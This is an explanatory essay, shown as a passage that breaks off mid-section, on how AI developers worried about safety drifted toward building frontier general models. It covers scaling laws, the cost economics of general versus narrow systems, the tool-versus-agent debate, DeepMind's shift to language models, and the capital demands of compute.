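# Why AI developers who worry about safety end up building frontier general systems

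## What it means for an AI developer to drift

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are run by people who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In May 2023, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times, in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers from the field and pointed out that the industry's leaders were warning about technology they were building. The leaders kept building it, and at a later session of the World Economic Forum, Amodei, appearing with Hassabis, warned again that something could go wrong if every developer raced ahead without guardrails.

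Critics think AI developers who worry about safety began with cautious intentions but abandoned them under pressure from money and competition. The developers say they expected someone to build the technology anyway and thought it better to be among the builders. Each side may be right about something different, and finding out requires a definition of drift strict enough to exclude some developers.

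### The basic vocabulary

An AI model is a program that gets most of its abilities from training rather than from hand-written rules. In training, computers adjust the model's parameters (internal numbers, sometimes billions of them) until it does better at a measurable task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity this takes. Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, data and parameters. Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that several people who later founded the company developed "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data.

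A narrow system does one kind of task. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go, and its AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. A general system can do many kinds of task, like the chatbots that draft letters, translate and write software. The extreme case is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which the journalist Hal Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes as a hypothetical program that can perform intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Because that standard keeps rising, a company that only wants to stay at the frontier still has to train stronger models every year.

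Researchers also distinguish capability research, which is meant to make models able to do more, from safety research, which is meant to keep them from doing harm. In practice the two overlap. Anthropic sorts its projects into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (checking whether that training worked). A model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer in some respects and also easier to sell, so a project's label is weak evidence of which way a developer is moving.

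### The developers

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in November 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought it in January 2014 and later merged it with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from its funders. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic in 2021 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). Mint reports in *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* that Dario Amodei had left OpenAI after disagreements over its direction and its approach to safety. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and another signer of the 2023 statement, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said it would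 safely build an AI far more capable than humans and sell nothing before then.

### Three kinds of drift

An AI developer drifts when it says what it will do or avoid, and a gap later opens between that statement and what it does. The term does not imply wrongdoing or intent, since a developer can drift for excellent reasons or through a long series of small choices whose combined effect nobody considered.

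Drift can concern three things:

- **Aim.** A developer moves from some other work to building general AI.
- **Pace.** A developer that meant to follow the frontier starts to lead it.
- **Restraint.** A developer replaces binding limits on itself with looser ones.

An AI developer can keep its goal while abandoning its limits on how to pursue it. For example, a company might announce on its first day that it will build AGI, keep that aim for a decade, and still drop every limit it set on how fast to go.

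Anthropic offers the fullest record on the pace of development. In March 2023 it wrote that it generally did not publish its capability research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It had trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By the autumn of 2026, however, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to an Associated Press story, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

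The gap is real, but narrower than critics sometimes claim. In 2023 Anthropic explained why it did not publish certain research, but it did not promise to stay behind its rivals. In the same document, it argued that safety researchers need frontier models to work on, and that too much caution would leave the most careful of them studying systems far behind the frontier.

### What drift is not

A developer that pursues an aim it has held from the start has not drifted, however alarming the aim may be. People who think nobody should build AGI can object to a company founded to build it, but their objection is to the decision to found it.

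An honest change of belief is harder to separate from drift. A developer learns something, says so, and gives its reasons before or while it acts. If the earlier statement was about aim or pace, this brings the developer's words back in line with its conduct. But a binding limit is meant to hold even when the company would rather be free of it, so a company that announces the end of such a limit is being honest and has still drifted in restraint. Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 fits this description. Mint reports that the company removed a commitment to pause development on its own if adequate safety measures were not in place. A series of honest revisions can also be suspicious if they all point the same way, because new evidence about a dangerous technology ought to favor going slower at least some of the time.

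In deception, the gap exists from the first day because the speaker never meant the statement. To outsiders, this can look exactly like drift. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic's post on an effective altruism forum, describes a case where the two are hard to tell apart. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, believed after conversations with Amodei that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke with Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would train frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment.

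The post quotes a list of six possible explanations. The listeners may have read too much into what Amodei said, or he may have expressed himself badly. He may have changed his mind. He may have chosen ambiguous words to reassure an important backer, lied outright, or deceived himself. Only some of these are drift. The company had no statement to depart from if the listeners misread him, and no real intention to abandon if he lied. An unannounced change of mind is drift in the plain sense, and self-deception probably is too, since a person who is fooling himself can move a long way without noticing. The public record, which consists largely of listeners' later recollections of private conversations, does not settle which explanation is right.

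### Hard cases

DeepMind's aim did not drift. In August 2010, Hassabis gave a talk titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", and Hodson reports that the company's mission from its founding was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis later told Fortune that "we wanted to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence." If so, DeepMind did not drift from following to leading either, because it intended to lead from the start.

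OpenAI made public its aim of building AGI, and its wish to lead the field, while it was still small. In its founding announcement (OpenAI, 2015), Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that human-level AI might come within reach at some unpredictable time, that it would then be important to have a leading research institution working for the good of all, and that they hoped OpenAI would become one. This was not quite a promise to build AGI, but OpenAI became explicit soon afterwards. On an early web page, from when it had 60 researchers and engineers, it gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and argued that being at the forefront of the field would let it influence how AGI came about.

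The charge that OpenAI drifted must therefore rest mainly on its early promise to work without needing a financial return. Axios, in *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, concluded that Musk's lawsuit over that promise had exposed how far the industry's leaders had moved from their original rhetoric. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

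Individuals can be harder to judge than companies. Suppose a professor studies why large models fail in unexpected ways. Her university cannot afford the compute to train such models, and outside access to a company's model does not let her examine or alter its internals, so she moves to a frontier lab. In her first year she does the same research on better equipment. In the second she helps fix a training problem because her experiments depend on the result. By the fourth she spends most of her time making the lab's general model better at programming. Her aim may have drifted without her ever making what felt like a decision, or she may have the same aim and be doing the lab's work in order to pursue it. One way to find out is to ask whether she would go back to her old questions if the university could offer her the same compute. If she would, her aim has not changed.

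### What counts as evidence

A claim that a developer has drifted needs a dated statement, a record of what the developer did later, and some view of what would have happened otherwise.

The date matters because companies edit their websites. In the version of its founding announcement now on its site, OpenAI says it believes AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." A copy published on launch day by Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, ends the phrase with "as is possible safely." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, also has the longer wording. It is unclear when or why "safely" was dropped, and the change may have been an accident. Someone who knows only today's text might accuse OpenAI of breaking its word whenever it withholds a model on safety grounds, but the 2015 wording allowed for this from the beginning.

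Later conduct means what a developer trains, releases, spends and gives up. New statements are weaker evidence because they are often what is in dispute. Recollections are weaker still. Hassabis's remark to Fortune, for example, is useful evidence mainly because the title of his 2010 talk is consistent with it.

The hardest part of an argument about drift is establishing what would have happened otherwise, and people often leave it out. If Anthropic had not released Claude 3 Opus, a rival might have released an equally strong model within weeks, or the field might have moved a little more slowly. The gap between Anthropic's words and its conduct would be the same in both cases, but the release would have had a very different effect on the world.

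### Two accounts of the record

In their boldest claim, critics predict that a lab will weaken any safety commitment that conflicts with its growth. This could happen without anyone lying. The lab could employ many sincere people and spend large sums on safety research, so long as none of it delays an important model. In this account, employees who object tend to leave, and those who stay find reasons why each step was responsible. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, offers a milder diagnosis. It attributes the industry's race to incentives and to self-serving bias, the habit of finding good arguments for whatever benefits oneself, but does not judge whether rapid development is wrong. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, released in November 2026 just before Anthropic's shares began trading, is harsher and accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to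 build it first.

Critics can easily make their prediction untestable. If a lab gives something up for safety, they can reply that the good publicity was worth more than the sacrifice. Anyone who seriously holds this view should say in advance what kind of sacrifice would count against it.

The main rival account is that the developers chose this course openly. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, grants that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls the company's decision to build it "a calculated bet." Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. It also describes commercial success as central to its mission because it allows research on frontier models. The evidence favours this account of the developers' aims, since DeepMind, OpenAI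 and Anthropic all told the public early on roughly what they meant to build. The account does less to explain their pace and restraint. A reason for being at the frontier does not justify any particular speed there, and a company that openly accepts a risk still has to explain why it later loosens its limits on that risk.

Two events in the autumn of 2026 bear on whether "whenever" is accurate in the critics' prediction. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In his essay, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said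 the company first wanted better security and better alignment, meaning closer agreement between a model's behaviour and human intentions. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Both decisions are weak evidence against the claim that developers always weaken their commitments. Six weeks is short, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see a serious loss. A better test may come in January 2027. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Extending it while a competitor pulls ahead would be the kind of sacrifice that critics predict developers won't make.

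## Why general models displace narrow ones

DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI, but neither expected to reach it through a chatbot. In their early years both trained software to play games, and OpenAI also trained a robot hand. By 2023 each had made a general language model its main project, and so had several companies that had shown little interest in AGI. One explanation is that general models worked better and earned more than the alternatives. If so, a cautious developer that wanted to stay at the frontier had little choice about what kind of system to build. This explanation fits language and software well but parts of science less well, and some of the shift came from companies copying one another rather than from the technology's advantages.

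### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of the technical case is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributed this to the exponential fall in the price of computation, and said that most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

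The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go some 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, in Sutton's account, building in human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but then progress stalled and a method based on search or learning did better.

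Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). Sutton's own examples give critics some grounds to disagree, because modern vision networks still have convolution built in, a human design that makes a network look for the same pattern everywhere in an image.

Sutton's bitter lesson explains why developers stopped writing expert knowledge into their programs, but not why they stopped building a separate program for each task. Sutton was praising general methods, and a general method can produce a narrow system. The final version of AlphaGo learned from millions of games against itself, which is the kind of method Sutton had in mind, yet it could only play Go.

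### Scaling laws

That explanation came from work on language. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew:

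L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the compute spent on training and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The formula assumes that the developer has plenty of text and picks the best model size for the budget. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. If a model starts with a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 5%, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss to about 2.67 and raises the probability to about 7%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times more compute.

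These returns are poor, but developers were persuaded to spend more because the returns were predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could train small models cheaply and forecast how a very expensive one would perform, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Few research projects come with a forecast like that. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slope can change from one setting to another, so the forecast could be wrong.

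Kaplan and colleagues also tested their models on kinds of text the models had not been trained on, such as books and Wikipedia. The models did somewhat worse there, but the gap stayed roughly constant as they improved on the kind of text used in training. Scaling up a model to predict web pages better therefore also made it more general, because it got better at predicting other writing at no extra cost. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, guided the project.

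Two years later a team at DeepMind corrected the recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times more compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They modelled the loss as

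L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, so making one of them very large while neglecting the other wastes compute. Part of the earlier error came from using one training schedule for runs of every length, which made models trained on less text look worse than they needed to.

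To test the new recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks and needed much less compute to run, because the compute per token rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

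### How scaling works in 2026

The 2022 recipe from Hoffmann and colleagues minimised the compute used to train a model and ignored the compute used to run it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts both, including the extra compute and the benefit of having a model try the same question several times. By that measure, it is more efficient to train on even more text than the 2022 recipe advised.

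Developers also now spend heavily on post-training, which follows the initial training on text (pretraining) and often uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for solving problems. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training. Size had become a less reliable advantage. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals.

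Pretraining has since recovered. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its base models on code it had kept out of training. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell greatly by GPT-6.2. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concluded that progress had not stalled. The test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

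Ord is also sceptical about post-training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when running the model. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that this estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

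OpenAI put successive rounds of post-training on top of one general base model. Reinforcement learning rewards success at particular tasks, so a company could in principle train one model for programming and another, from scratch, for chemistry. But the base already holds the language and background knowledge that nearly every task needs, and it makes little sense to repeat that training for a second model.

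### A worked example of the costs

Suppose a narrow system costs $20 million to build, while a general model costs $500 million to train and then $2 million to adapt to each task.

For 10 tasks, narrow systems cost $200 million in total and the general model costs $520 million. The general model becomes cheaper at about 28 tasks. For 100 tasks, the narrow systems cost $2 billion and the general model costs $700 million.

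The general model's cost advantage grows once it has been built, because its owner has already spent the $500 million. The next task costs $2 million with the general model and $20 million without it. Many customers will accept slightly worse performance for a tenth of the price. The owner can also spread the cost of improvements across tasks, so another $100 million upgrade that helps all 100 tasks costs $1 million per task. The maker of a narrow system has to pay for every improvement out of the revenue from one task.

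Running costs can reverse the result. Suppose the general model costs 1 cent per use and the narrow system costs 0.1 cents. The narrow system costs $18 million more to set up but saves 0.9 cents per use, so it becomes cheaper overall after 2 billion uses. A payment network that checks every card transaction for fraud could pass that number quickly, while a firm that drafts legal letters never will. If the general model's price fell to 0.2 cents per use, the threshold would rise to 18 billion uses.

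The example also assumes that $2 million is enough to adapt the general model. For some problems it isn't, because the model's training data contain too little of what the task requires. A narrow system can then be the better choice at almost any price.

### From tools to agents

A general model that only answers questions might still seem fairly safe. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar in the early 2010s, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, then leaves the decision to the driver. An agent, by contrast, carries out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought that even an AGI could work as a tool, and that it would be far safer that way.

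In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. Most people who ask for directions want to reach a destination and would happily let the AI drive. Requiring a human to approve each step also limits how fast the process can go. If the human accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As the AI improves, its owner gains more by removing the human, who can also usefully check less of its work.

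The other part is about intelligence. A system that can choose which data to look at, when to run an experiment or how long to think will often learn more than one that passively receives data. Gwern added a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool, so having the option to act cannot make it less capable. This holds only if the agent has learned when to decline. The proof is also about capability, while Karnofsky's case for tools was mainly about safety.

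Tools and agents may specialise, but customers who buy a system that combines them still get an agent. Most of the knowledge in a language model comes from predicting fixed text, which involves no action, and a fairly simple agent could consult such a model when it needs to. This specialisation mostly affects where the combined system's intelligence comes from.

Events have supported Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, observes that laboratories are trying to make their models act on their own because users want it and it makes business sense. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the industry's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its overall computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents.

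### DeepMind turns to language

DeepMind is a good test of these arguments because its founder, Demis Hassabis, initially believed that language was the wrong route to intelligence. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby met Hassabis regularly for almost three years before writing *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of the company. A chapter excerpted in UX Magazine quotes DeepMind's original business plan, which rejected the hypothesis "that language is intelligence expressed."

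Hassabis had two reasons for his doubts. First, he thought someone could understand quite a lot from reading all of Wikipedia, but probably not what a glass weighs or what happens when it falls on the floor. Researchers call the difficulty of connecting words to experience the grounding problem. Second, he assumed that human behaviour was too varied for any body of text to capture. He now thinks he misjudged both. People who rate a model's answers have experienced the world, so some of their grounding passes into the model, and the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet turned out to cover most of what people do.

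His early strategy followed from those doubts. If a machine had to act to understand, it needed a world to act in, and games were the easiest to provide. DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari games by 2013 and went on to master Go. *What just happened?*, written by someone who joined DeepMind in 2018 and was at OpenAI by 2021, describes a small, secretive team that spent years on simulated environments. One environment, Gaia, was a huge virtual world in which agents would hunt and eat each other and so repeat parts of evolution. Nothing came of it, as far as the writer remembers. Even DeepMind's language researchers worked in game-like settings around 2018 and 2019, training virtual characters to follow instructions.

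DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence" (quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong post).

That began to change when Geoffrey Irving arrived at DeepMind from OpenAI. Irving knew that OpenAI had already built unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not say so openly, but he told his new colleagues that they needed to do better, and he rewrote for them a paper from his time at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough." He argued in it that language already stores the knowledge of people who have lived in the world, and that Hassabis had therefore exaggerated the grounding problem. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement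 learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. Hassabis had expected this to fail because it "seemed too easy."

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, building large language models went from a research project to DeepMind's main job. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" and demanded that DeepMind pivot to building one, according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Google rushed out a chatbot called Bard and made the newly merged Google DeepMind responsible for Gemini, its family of general models.

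DeepMind started building large language models in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, because someone with inside knowledge of a rival persuaded DeepMind that they worked. Commercial pressure cannot explain that decision, although competition already played a part in it. ChatGPT's release later led DeepMind to prioritize language models over almost everything else.

Hassabis never seems to have come to like the result. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026. He had been handing over responsibility for Gemini while his interest moved toward science and drug discovery, according to Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, promised to "double down on our Gemini models," according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*.

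OpenAI went through a smaller version of the same change. In 2019 its robotics team trained a robot hand in simulation and used it to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI closed the team in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, explained that progress came faster in fields with plenty of data, which robotics lacked. Language models learn from text that billions of people have already written, but a robotics team has to produce most of its data itself. *What just happened?* describes a long unpublished document that Amodei wrote around 2018 in favour of what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. By 2021 he had led the push to GPT-3.

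### Is generality an attractor?

An attractor is an end state that developers reach from many different starting points. For generality to be an attractor, developers would need to have started with other kinds of systems and moved to general ones for their own reasons. Many companies now build general language models, but that alone does not show that generality is an attractor, because they could be following a leader.

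| Developer | Starting point | Move to general language models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Games, robotics and language research | First GPT model in 2018 |
| DeepMind | Games and simulated worlds | Began Gopher in 2020, after Irving came from OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Business software | Backed OpenAI from 2019 and later trained its own models |
| Meta | Social networks and advertising | Released a model patterned on GPT-3 in 2022, then its Llama models from 2023 |
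| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading | Founded in 2023 to build general models |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | None: Musk founded it to compete in this field | Released its first chatbot in 2023 |

These six developers did start from different places. When Facebook, now Meta, tried to buy DeepMind, Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg did not seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Meta now builds general models too. But the six mostly did not arrive at general models independently, since only OpenAI moved before another company had shown that the approach worked. DeepSeek and xAI came after ChatGPT, and xAI has built general models from the start.

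Developers also shared a mistake, which is direct evidence of copying. Hoffmann and colleagues listed the largest language models of their day, and four of them, each from a different group of developers, had been trained on about 300 billion tokens. These models ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters and should have needed quite different amounts of text, so developers who had worked out the best amount independently would probably not have arrived at the same number. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the figure to the advice of Kaplan's team and the example of GPT-3, then used their own model, Chinchilla, to show that it was far too low.

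Copying has also been easy. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) reconstructed pretraining progress from 2019 to 2025 using openly published training recipes and datasets, with a new recipe and dataset for each year. A newcomer could have started from the same materials.

Still, companies stop copying things that don't make money, and no developer on the list has given up general models. The start-up Magic had a strong reason to look for another way, because it lacks the huge stock of chips that the leading laboratories use. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic describes how it matched the base version of one of DeepSeek's strongest models with about a fiftieth of the compute. It still built a general model, but trained it more efficiently. Magic believes that pretraining, reinforcement learning and the ability to handle long documents are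 enough to automate AI research.

A developer that spreads its research across several approaches may also fall behind. *Book Review*, a post on the Millicosm blog about Mallaby's book, blames Google's weak position in mid-2026 partly on Hassabis's wider range of projects, which included weather prediction, automated theorem proving and new ways of generating text and video. Albergotti put Google about six months behind the frontier in programming that August. But Google also suffered from internal power struggles and departing staff, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The reviewer concedes that it was reasonable to prepare for a change of method before AGI.

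While text is the most plentiful training data, developers that want to build AGI or sell to many markets at once therefore seem likely to converge on general models even without imitating each other. Imitation explains much of the timing and many of the details. Imitation and the pull toward generality also reinforce each other, because each company that joins publishes methods and trains staff that make it easier for the next.

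### The case for narrow AI

AlphaFold is the strongest counterexample, because it did a job that no chatbot of the time could have done. DeepMind began the project in 2018 to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Laboratories had determined too few structures for ordinary training to succeed. The team compensated with huge databases of raw sequences, in which related proteins from different organisms contain clues about which parts lie close together. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and researchers in 190 countries use it, according to Exame's *Google DeepMind desfaz equipe premiada com Nobel para reforçar aposta em IA* (2026). Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for it.

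By July 2026, DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects, some built around Gemini, and nearly a quarter of those who had been full-time staff had left the company. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* presents this as the end of DeepMind's strategy of giving a dedicated team one major scientific problem. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said only that the strategy had "evolved."

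Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* gives a less dramatic explanation. AlphaFold had largely done what DeepMind built it to do, many of the moves were more than a year old, and outside researchers were already extending the work. Some of the staff had gone to other specialised projects, in enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Randolph's account fits the facts better, but even on that account narrow projects have a lasting disadvantage, because they can succeed and end, and their staff then need other work. A general model always has another task to improve at, so over the years it tends to end up with the staff and the budget.

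Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed a broader alternative in 2019 called Comprehensive AI Services. In it, a large collection of specialised systems could together do anything an AGI could, including developing new services, without any single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler accepted that someone might still build dangerous agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated." So far, the industry has instead built many services on one base model. The likely reason, as in the cost example, is that a separate model for each service would mean paying repeatedly for the same general knowledge.

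More recent proposals mostly accept some generality and try to remove the ability to act. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own, and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The same year, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should prevent any one system from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. Both proposals are better than a ban on all general systems because they would let developers keep most of the savings from a shared model.

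Developers that sold only tools would give up the extra revenue from agents, which is where Gwern's argument applies. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but doubts that this would last, because researchers will build agents anyway. A single developer could still sell only tools, but it would have to accept slower growth than its rivals or find customers who value human control enough to pay for it. Hospitals and air traffic authorities might, though most buyers of programming help probably would not.

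## How the cost of compute changes an organisation

A general model may be the cheapest way to serve many markets, but its developer has to pay to build it before any customer pays to use it. Donors covered OpenAI's early bills. By 2026 the leading developers were spending tens of billions of dollars a year, funded by cloud companies, investment funds, customers and, in Anthropic's case, the stock market. Many explanations of why cautious developers changed start with this shift in funding.

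### The capital loop

Better models need more compute, as the scaling laws predict. A developer needs capital to buy that compute, investors expect a return on their capital, and the developer needs to sell products to provide that return. Because customers can easily switch to a better model, the products need a model near the frontier. That model takes more compute than the last one did, so the developer has to raise more capital.

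Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to $1.4 billion in three years. Developers also pay for experiments and for running finished models. Anthropic's total spending on compute tripled in 2025 to $7.33 billion, more than half of its operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that it spent almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026.

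Larger companies own most of the data centres. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, and Google's parent Alphabet forecast $175 billion to $185 billion, though not all of either sum was for AI. AI developers rent much of this capacity under long contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay more than $475 billion over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030.

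Spread evenly, Anthropic's commitments come to between $48 billion and $68 billion a year. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. That revenue would roughly cover the contracts and leave little for anything else, so Anthropic needs sales to keep growing, or at least not fall.

AI developers seem to need new models to keep their sales up. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, and models that anyone can download trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete,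 according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

The 80% figure exaggerates the pressure, because many of those customers would have kept using an older Claude if no new one had come out. According to a September 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times, slower progress would hardly reduce Anthropic's revenue, since its models were already intelligent enough for most business users. That seems plausible if every developer slows down, but customers can leave if only one falls behind. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, when Zvi thought its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. The summer may also have reduced demand.

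### What donors could pay for

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the company says its non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The table shows how long various sums would have paid for Anthropic's compute at its early 2026 spending rate.

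| Money | Amount | Compute it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's gifts to OpenAI | $38 million | Less than a day |
| All donations to OpenAI's non-profit | About $130 million | Less than three days |
| The Gates Foundation's entire budget for 2026 | $9 billion | Six months |
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | $13 billion | Nearly nine months |

If the Gates Foundation, one of the largest charities in the world, had closed all its health programmes and given the money to a single AI developer, the money would have run out by the summer. A donor willing to do this would also have to give several times more within a few years, with no revenue in return.

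In 2017 compute cost much less, and a very rich donor could still have paid for it, but OpenAI's founders were planning for the higher costs they expected later.

### OpenAI looks for money

Michigan Public reports that by 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. They agreed about the need for money but fought over who would be in charge. OpenAI has published some of their correspondence, and Musk's lawsuit made more of it public.

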